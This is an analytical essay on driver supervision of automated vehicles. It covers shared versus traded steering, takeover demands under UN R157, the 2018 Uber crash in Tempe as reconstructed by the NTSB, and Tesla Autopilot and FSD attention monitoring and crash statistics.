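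Suppose a motorcycle is alongside in the left lane and the driver hasn't seen it. Under traded control, the system releases the steering and the driver steers into the motorcycle. Under shared control, the wheel's resistance might make the driver look again, or the driver might dismiss it as a nuisance and push harder. A system strong enough to overpower the driver would prevent this crash. But if the sensors had missed the motorcycle and the system began the lane change, it would also overpower the driver's attempt to correct the error. In the earlier formula, a stronger system reduces f, the chance that the human spoils a correct decision, but also h, the chance that the human corrects an error.

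When the system makes the mistake, the driver can override it under either design, but the conflict starts at different times. A driver sharing control has both hands on the wheel and feels the car begin to turn, while one who has traded control away may first have to see that something is wrong and then reach for the wheel.

### Six pitfalls and two remedies

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink developed their arguments over ten years of debates in front of students. De Winter opens with six pitfalls of automation, which researchers have mostly studied in traded control:

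| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation or mode awareness | People lose track of the road, or of what the system is doing | A driver doesn't know whether lane keeping is on |
| Deskilling | People lose skills that they no longer practise | Some Tesla drivers felt uneasy when they went back to a manual car |
| Unbalanced workload | Long periods with little to do end in a sudden emergency | An operator faces dozens of alarms at once |
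| Behavioural adaptation | People use up the added safety by taking more risk | Drivers in a simulator went faster with adaptive cruise control |
| Misuse | People rely on the system too much | Drivers braked later when the automation had always worked before |
| Disuse | People switch off a system that would help them | False alarms annoy a driver into disabling it |

The evidence for some of these is weaker than for others. De Winter finds only correlational studies of deskilling, such as one in which long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew worse by hand than short-haul pilots. In a 1958 experiment, people who returned to a simulated flying task after a year or two performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is soon enough for someone who can practise before flying again, but not for a driver who has to steer within seconds. Automation can also improve drivers'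 awareness of the road when they are motivated to pay attention, because it frees them from steering.

Abbink blames the pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. He argues that a driver who has to catch the system's mistakes should stay involved in the steering. Airlines can trade control safely because they select and train their pilots, put two of them in the cockpit and usually have more time to deal with a failure. Drivers have none of these advantages, but shared control at least lets them feel what the system is doing.

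Two simulator studies support him. In the first, drivers who shared control with the system strayed less from the centre of the lane than drivers steering alone, and less than the system did when drivers took their hands off the wheel. That looks like complementarity in the strict sense. But this system used small forces and steered rather poorly by itself, so the study doesn't show that shared control beats a system designed to steer alone. In the second, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed the steering over to the automation drove off the road.

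De Winter replies that a sensor failing just before a curve is very unlucky, and that engineers can study such failures and fix them. But a Level 2 driver is there to catch rare failures. He is more convincing about everyday driving, where the gains from sharing are small. In one simulator study, shared control on a narrow road reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. The drivers also sped up, from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h, although weakening the steering force at higher speeds could prevent this.

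His strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency swerves around a pedestrian. De Winter supposes that the system swerves correctly in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the study's crash rates, he calculates how many collisions would result from 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 10 |
| Driver and system, with strong guidance | 55 |
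| Driver and system, with weak guidance | 228 |

Shared control does badly here because a correct swerve still needs the driver's cooperation. De Winter adds that the system alone would do better even if it were right only 75% of the time. But in this study traded control disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not override a swerve, whether it was right or wrong. The result is a good argument for letting a reliable system swerve by itself, but a much weaker guide to ordinary trips on which the driver supervises and can take over at any moment.

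The two also disagree about automatic emergency braking, which is a form of traded control because the system brakes without the driver. Abbink leaves it out of the debate because it acts only at the last moment and nobody relies on it to slow the car in normal traffic. De Winter accuses him of removing an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink is right that emergency braking causes little of the inattention he worries about, but the example shows that his advice to avoid traded control is too broad. A car could share the steering with the driver for most of a trip and still brake by itself to avoid a crash.

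Petermeijer, the referee, describes a test-track study that compared both designs using the same control software. The software steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over and the automation switched off. Under shared control, they could correct the path without switching the automation off, but had to work against its force. The drivers preferred shared control. Petermeijer also warns that little evidence supports Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. A driver could have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

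Petermeijer thinks the choice depends largely on how much warning the system can give. On a simple road it can ask for help early, so trading control is reasonable. Where the system may fail at any moment, drivers should share control, and in the most complex city traffic they may have to steer alone. He presents this as a hypothesis. Abbink accepts much of it, since he would trade control once manufacturers are ready to take responsibility while their systems drive. He and de Winter seem to disagree mainly about how soon that will be. In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025) also favour combining the strengths of drivers and automation during the transition, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't settle which design does this better.

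### Feeling in control and being in control

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports an experiment on both designs at Delft University of Technology. The researchers tested whether drivers' behaviour matched the control they said they had. The 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, were mostly students and academics. Each sat in a fixed simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

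Participants drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so participants repeatedly had to overtake despite oncoming vehicles. After practice runs, each participant drove once without automation, then four times with shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. A run took about 103 seconds. In every automated run, the system at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail and that they had to intervene if it did.

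In the shared mode, the driver and the system could always turn the wheel together. In the traded mode, the system stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

The researchers measured what drivers did and compared the two modes:

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded | Size of difference, in standard deviations | p-value |
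|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Conflict between the two steering forces | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals | No clear difference | 0.00 | 0.99 |
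| Jerkiness of the car's path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the system's planned path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Drivers seem to have caught the failures earlier and with less effort when they shared control. This fits Abbink's argument, but some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured it. They timed a driver's reaction from the start of a conflict between the two forces in the shared mode, but from the change in authority in the traded mode. They also defined a takeover differently in each mode. The longer time to collision is better evidence because it means the same thing in both modes, though the difference was modest.

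After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered whether they had enough control, understood the car, were working together with it, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted it, and whether the car understood their intentions. Exploratory comparisons suggested that participants rated shared control higher on every statement except those about being understood and feeling responsible.

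George and colleagues had made 15 predictions about how the ratings would relate to behaviour, and only one held up. The more the two steering forces conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). But the car was following a pre-recorded path and took no account of what drivers wanted. Careful tuning can evidently make drivers feel understood by such a system, so the feeling is poor evidence that a system tracks human reasons.

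The researchers had also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). The other 13 predicted relationships were not statistically significant. Among 15 tests at the 5% level, one significant result by chance would not be surprising, and the reaction-time result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed real relationships.

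If drivers who react more slowly do feel more in control, complacency may be the reason. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control had both higher ratings for feeling in control and faster reactions. But their statistical model adjusts for the mode, so complacency could still explain why, within the same mode, a driver who felt more in control reacted later. They suggest instead that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like being in control. Either way, drivers' sense of control would be a bad guide to their ability to prevent a crash.

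Drivers felt fairly responsible in both modes, apparently because they had been told they were, even though the system made the job harder. Some said they felt less responsible when the shared system forced the wheel against them, and others when the traded system left them with nothing to do. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers accept responsibility without giving them much more ability to prevent a crash, which is how responsibility conflict arises.

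The experiment can't show which design is safer overall. The system always made the dangerous mistake and the driver always had the chance to correct it, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the system is right and the driver is wrong. Both modes were also deliberately basic, and the traded-control mode gave no audible warning.

### A formal model of taking over

*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) uses game theory to work out when control should change hands. The players are the human and the automation, and at each step each player either waits or acts to change control. They share the goal of minimising a total cost, which includes the cost of driving with whoever is in control and a penalty each time either player acts.

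The rules favour the human. When the human is driving, control passes to the automation only if both act, so the automation can never take control from an unwilling human. When the automation is driving, control always passes to the human if both act, but only with probability p if the human acts alone. Banik and Hovakimyan use p to represent uncertainty about the human's intent.

Let D be the future cost that would be saved if the human drove instead of the automation, h the human's cost of acting and a the automation's. (This h is different from the h in the earlier formula.) A human acting alone gains p × D on average and pays h, so it is worth acting when

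D ≥ h / p

The automation should join in when the extra certainty is worth more than a, which means when D is greater than a / (1 − p). If h is 2, a is 3 and p is 0.5, the human should act alone when D is between 4 and 6, and both should act when D is above 6. When the human is driving, the two should hand control to the automation if doing so saves at least h + a, which is 5 in this example.

The solution isn't always unique, although Banik and Hovakimyan describe it that way. With the same costs, but with p lowered to 0.2 and D set to 6, the two players save 6 if both act, at a total cost of 5, so they gain 1. But if both are waiting, neither gains by acting alone. The human would incur a cost of 2 for an average saving of 1.2, and the automation would incur a cost of 3 and save nothing. Two players with the same goal can therefore both keep waiting when they would do better by acting together.

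In the paper's driving example, a vehicle follows a straight road, a left-hand bend and another straight. With one set of penalties for human and automated driving, the automation drives the bend. With another, the human drives most of the way. The model therefore predicts who should drive only after someone has assigned a penalty to each kind of driving. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it with calculations, not with human drivers. It also leaves out attention conflict, because it doesn't account for the human driving worse after a long period of looking away.

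### Looking away and taking back control

A Level 3 car must warn the driver before it hands back control, because the driver may be looking away. UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for cars with Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". A handover goes like this:

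1. The system detects that it will soon reach a limit, such as the end of the motorway, and alerts the driver.
2. The car keeps driving while the driver gets ready. Any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else switches off.
3. The driver takes over, and the system stops driving.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop by itself, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, usually in its own lane and at no more than about 4 metres per second squared.

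After a severe failure, the car may begin the stop at once. The driver can also override the system at any time, according to the regulation's introduction in the copy published by MarkLines. So even in a Level 3 car, the driver's commands take priority over the system's, including when the driver has just looked up from a film.

At 95 km/h, a car covers about 264 metres in the 10 seconds before it has to start braking. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 6.6 seconds and 87 metres, for a total of about 350 metres. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes. The change increased the distance a car can cover in 10 seconds at the limit from 167 metres to 361 metres.

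The system has to drive safely for all of that distance. If lane markings end half a kilometre ahead, the driver has 10 seconds. If a tyre falls off a lorry 50 metres ahead, a takeover request comes too late to help, and the car has to brake or swerve by itself. The notice period makes up for the driver's inattention only when the system can detect its limits early or keep driving for a while after reaching them.

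### How long drivers need

Researchers have run a great many experiments on takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled average takeover times from 129 studies of systems at Level 2 or above. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when:

- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device such as a phone
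- they were not doing another task that required looking at something
- they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment
- the request came as a sound or a vibration, rather than only as a visual signal or not at all

They found no consistent effect of age. The benefit of practice is a problem for the experiments, because a participant making their fifth takeover of the afternoon is better prepared than an owner who hasn't had a takeover request for a month.

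Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. If 99 drivers take over in 3 seconds and one needs 15, the average is 3.12 seconds, but the slowest driver would miss a 10-second deadline. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so conditions that slow down a typical driver probably also increase the number of very slow drivers.

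Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they did it. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Fatigue, alcohol and tasks that leave the hands free can affect how well people drive after a takeover. Drivers with more time generally take longer to resume control but tend to drive better when they do. A slow takeover can therefore be a good sign if the driver spent the time looking around, and a regulator who judged cars only by takeover speed might reward the wrong design.

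Turning the wheel or pressing a pedal when the car asks for help shows that the driver is awake and has reached the controls, but not that the driver understands why the car asked. A better test would also measure what the driver does over the next several seconds, including whether they check the mirrors, hold the lane and brake smoothly.

### What became of Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz said in 2021 that it was the first company to receive certification for a Level 3 system. According to de Winter and colleagues, the system was limited to specific motorway sections and speeds of up to 60 km/h so that it could operate reliably and give drivers 10 seconds' notice to take over. On a motorway, that speed limit makes it useful mainly in traffic jams. A higher limit would make the system more useful, but the car would travel farther during each takeover request. De Winter and colleagues note that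 some researchers want manufacturers to skip Level 3.

In Germany, Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit to 95 km/h. But the German press reported in January 2026 that the company was leaving the system out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, because of weak demand and high costs. In the United States, the company had offered a slower version, limited to 40 miles per hour, only in California and Nevada.

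China moved in the other direction in December 2025, when its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models for limited use on designated roads. A Changan car was allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

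## The test driver in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself around a test route while an Uber employee supervised from the driver's seat. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its system was still in development, so the employee had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

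### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards it from the left, at a point with no crosswalk. It was dark, but street lights lit the road.

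| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
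| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
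| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its past movement, and it discarded that history whenever the object's classification changed. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, from "vehicle" to "unknown object" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new object that had never moved and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along her lane with the traffic. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

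Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have softened the impact.

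The delay mattered less than the software's earlier failure to predict that Herzberg would walk into the car's path, even though it had tracked her for more than four seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

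### How the last defence came down to one person

The car had Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. They also said the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them at once.

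Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the car's emergency braking on and no reaction from the driver. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

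Uber had also removed the second operator, who until the autumn of 2017 sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, was still using two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining Uber operator had to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and occasionally look away to use the tablet.

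An attentive operator could probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is a bad job to give a person. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers may automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

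People are bad at monitoring because very little happens. In a classic experiment in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which it did twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each of the next three.

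Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. "Cannot" is too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught about seven in ten double steps after two hours. But a test driver may wait weeks for a dangerous error, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting rare failures.

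Taking over is also hard because physical skills fade without use, particularly judging how much to do and when, so a former expert may take over as a novice. Operators need time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A takeover usually means something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

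The Tempe crash fits only part of this account, because there is no sign that fading skill played a role. The operator had trained for at least three weeks and completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she only needed to brake. Her problem was that she looked up with about a second left to understand the scene and act.

A gradual decline in vigilance doesn't explain why she was looking down, either. Her phone account began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. Regular breaks help a driver whose attention is fading, but they do little for one who has decided that the car doesn't need watching.

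Bainbridge's most relevant advice is that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, nobody should build the system. Uber did nearly the opposite. Its software steered and braked in routine traffic but held back in an emergency and relied on the test driver to act.

A more recent response to Bainbridge, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though many of their solutions depend on people's ability to adapt. Uber depended on this too, because it had trained its operators to anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks but hadn't given its software the same ability. Relying on human judgement this way was reasonable during development, as long as Uber made sure its operators were watching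 the road.

### Uber's supervision and the legal outcomes

Uber could monitor its operators through a camera facing them in each car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and the true number was probably higher because they checked so rarely. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

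The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed videos of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. A supervisor who had watched even a short clip of that trip would probably have noticed her looking down.

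Uber's self-driving unit also had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to address complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

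The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019, prosecutors said they found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

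Madeleine Clare Elish opens *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, but that this "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the person's expense.

Her first detailed example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The plant's operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But they had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank, and the indirect one was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault with the filters. Even so, news coverage focused on human error.

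The Tempe operator, by contrast, had enough control to prevent Herzberg's death and chose to give it up. She could see the road through the windscreen, nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the car would have braked whenever she pressed the pedal. She knew that Uber banned phones. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she hadn't touched it. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera facing her had filmed her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. The phone was out of view there, but the streaming records and the direction of her gaze are strong evidence against her.

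Elish's argument works better as a claim about how blame was divided. Only the operator has a criminal conviction. Yet at least four changes would probably have saved Herzberg or made the impact much less severe: an attentive operator, active Volvo braking, software that remembered where an object had been, and software that expected people to cross outside crosswalks. Only the operator controlled the first, and Uber controlled the other three. Apart from the operator herself, Uber also had the most influence over her attention, since it had removed her colleague and left most of the camera footage unwatched. Streetsblog reported that Uber later acknowledged underestimating how difficult the job would be.

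Media coverage seems to have followed the pattern Elish describes. MIT Technology Review noted that headlines initially focused on Uber but shifted within days. By contrast, most of the NTSB's findings concern the company and the regulators, although it still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

So the crash was only partly a case of responsibility conflict. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she received more of the punishment than her share of control justified. A conscientious operator whose mind wandered for four seconds after two hours of uneventful driving would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

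### What Uber changed, and what it couldn't fix

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with several changes:

- two people in every car, one watching the road and the other logging events and acting as a second lookout
- a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor
- at most four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two
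- Volvo's emergency braking left on, with new radar frequencies and a rule for which system takes priority
- no one-second delay, and hard braking even when it can only soften a crash
- software that keeps an object's history and expects people to cross outside crosswalks

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB was more cautious about how Uber had changed supervision, saying only that this "begins to address" the earlier deficiencies.

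A second operator makes it less likely that nobody is watching, but doesn't halve the problem. In a hypothetical case where each operator misses 20% of hazards, the pair would miss only 4% if their lapses were unrelated. But the two sit through the same uneventful hours in a car that both have learned to trust, and each may relax because the other is there. If half of each operator's lapses had a cause that affected both of them, the pair would miss at least 10%.

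Gaze monitoring, which carmakers also use to supervise customers, can alert a driver too late. The Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact. Based on the NTSB's figures for stopping in time, a chime that made her look up after three seconds would have left her about one second to spot Herzberg and start braking hard. A chime after four seconds would have come too late. The reports to supervisors would probably have helped more, because they could have ended her habit weeks earlier.

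Cameras also measure only where people look, which does not show what they notice. Bainbridge describes an older attempt to enforce attention by having operators write down instrument readings at intervals, and observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Test drivers can likewise look at a road without noticing what is on it. Both measures therefore reduce attention conflict without removing it, because the driver still spends hours waiting for something that almost never happens.

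Restoring Volvo's braking, by contrast, made the operator's attention less critical. So did a new top speed of 25 mph, because the car needs about a third as much distance to stop from that speed as from 44 mph. But Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, where its engineers could learn little about driving across a city. To develop a useful driverless taxi, Uber would have had to return to faster roads, where its operators would again have had only seconds to react. It sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in January 2021.

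## Customers as supervisors: Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Uber trained its test drivers for at least three weeks, paid them to watch the road and could check on them by camera. Tesla gives much the same job to anyone who has its software and an ordinary driving licence. Autopilot, which Tesla introduced in 2015, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns at junctions and follows a route across a city. Tesla renamed it from FSD Beta to FSD (Supervised) in 2024. Autopilot and FSD are both driver assistance systems (Level 2).

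Tesla's terms make the owner responsible. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that drivers must agree before using Autopilot to keep their hands on the wheel and remain in control of the car. Tesla also warned early users of FSD Beta that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The warning is honest, but agreeing to supervise the car doesn't make the owner any quicker at noticing a mistake.

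### How the car checks its driver

A sensor in the steering measures how much force the driver applies to the wheel. A resting hand usually applies a little, so the reading is some evidence that the driver is holding the wheel, but it doesn't show where the driver is looking. Drivers also use force on the wheel to take over, so the system displays a warning if it detects too little and switches off if it detects too much. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user said it was hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Another said they had been listening to music or talking on the phone and missed the reminders until the car prompted them to take over.

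The second check is a cabin camera, which estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. It can catch a driver looking down at a phone, which the steering sensor can't. It works less well when a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla's November 2026 software makes the camera check available more often in those cases. It also makes the check less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", which are settings for people who want the car to drive faster. Tesla gives no reason for this, and it is hard to think of a good one, since the driver has less time to react when the car is going faster.

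Neither check can establish whether the driver has understood what is ahead, or intends to do anything about it.

### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated system. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it.

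These drivers were watching the road, unlike Uber's operator. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and realised too late that it wouldn't. The group's chance of correcting the error (h in the earlier formula) was therefore at most 0.72, even though a cabin camera would have rated the drivers who crashed as attentive.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined how 76 drivers responded to this kind of event. Requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. The study did not assign trust at random, so trust may be correlated with other traits, but the result is consistent with the idea that drivers' expectations matter more than whether their hands are on the wheel.

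The 28% figure does not estimate what happens on public roads. Volunteers on a test track may assume the researchers won't let them hit anything, and half an hour of faultless driving followed by a staged failure is an unusual sequence. On the other hand, an owner may have had months of faultless driving.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports the same conclusion. Drivers supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. They did not consistently look at the hazard later. When driving manually, most of them had acted before a hazard fully developed, for instance by slowing down. A supervisor has a reason to wait, because the car may be about to slow down anyway.

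Researchers have also tested the reverse arrangement in a simulator, with the person driving and the automation stepping in only when a camera detects distraction. This keeps the driver in practice and expecting to act. The automation has to drive unaided only for the few seconds when the driver is looking away, which is a smaller task than driving the whole trip.

### What owners say about their own attention

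Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Autopilot and FSD Beta. In answers about the steering wheel, 39 people said they kept both hands on it and 13 said they usually kept one hand on it. Drivers readily accepted responsibility, and one expected to "lose in court" after blaming Autopilot for a crash.

The drivers were generally more vigilant with FSD Beta, and one described being "hyper aware". With Autopilot they relaxed and looked at the scenery, especially on familiar motorways. Autopilot had rarely failed, whereas FSD Beta made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. Their accounts describe attention conflict, since they gave better supervision to the system they trusted less. FSD has improved since those interviews, and its current users may well treat it as these drivers treated Autopilot.

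Some drivers said in interviews that automation made them more attentive, because they no longer had to keep the car in its lane and could check their mirrors or look further ahead. That is plausible for a motivated driver, but ordinary owners probably supervise less well than these interviews suggest. The researchers recruited through Tesla interest groups, Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, and people tend to describe their own driving generously.

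Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers who knew they had to stay alert formally satisfied the tracing condition for meaningful human control. This test seems too easy, because the condition requires someone who understands what the system can do, and a driver can know the rule about alertness without knowing that low sun may blind a camera. The researchers also chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns drivers that role, but the theory was partly meant to examine whether Tesla is entitled to do so.

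### Whether supervised cars crash less

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of crashes and insurance claims involving Nissan and BMW cars. The studies found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, whereas there is good evidence that automatic emergency braking does.

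Another IIHS study followed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. Over the weeks, warnings escalated less often because drivers responded sooner, but drivers also did more unrelated tasks while the system was on. A manufacturer that looked only at escalated warnings would have thought attention was improving. In 2024, the IIHS also evaluated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and rated 11 systems poor, including Autopilot and FSD Beta.

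Tesla's own figures look much better. They cover 12 months of driving in North America, and a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 845,915 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

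Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* explains how Tesla counts collisions. The figure of one major collision every 9.7 million km is based on 1,579 collisions in 9.48 billion miles, so chance is not a serious problem for the estimate. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, whoever was at fault, so it can't exclude a crash merely because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

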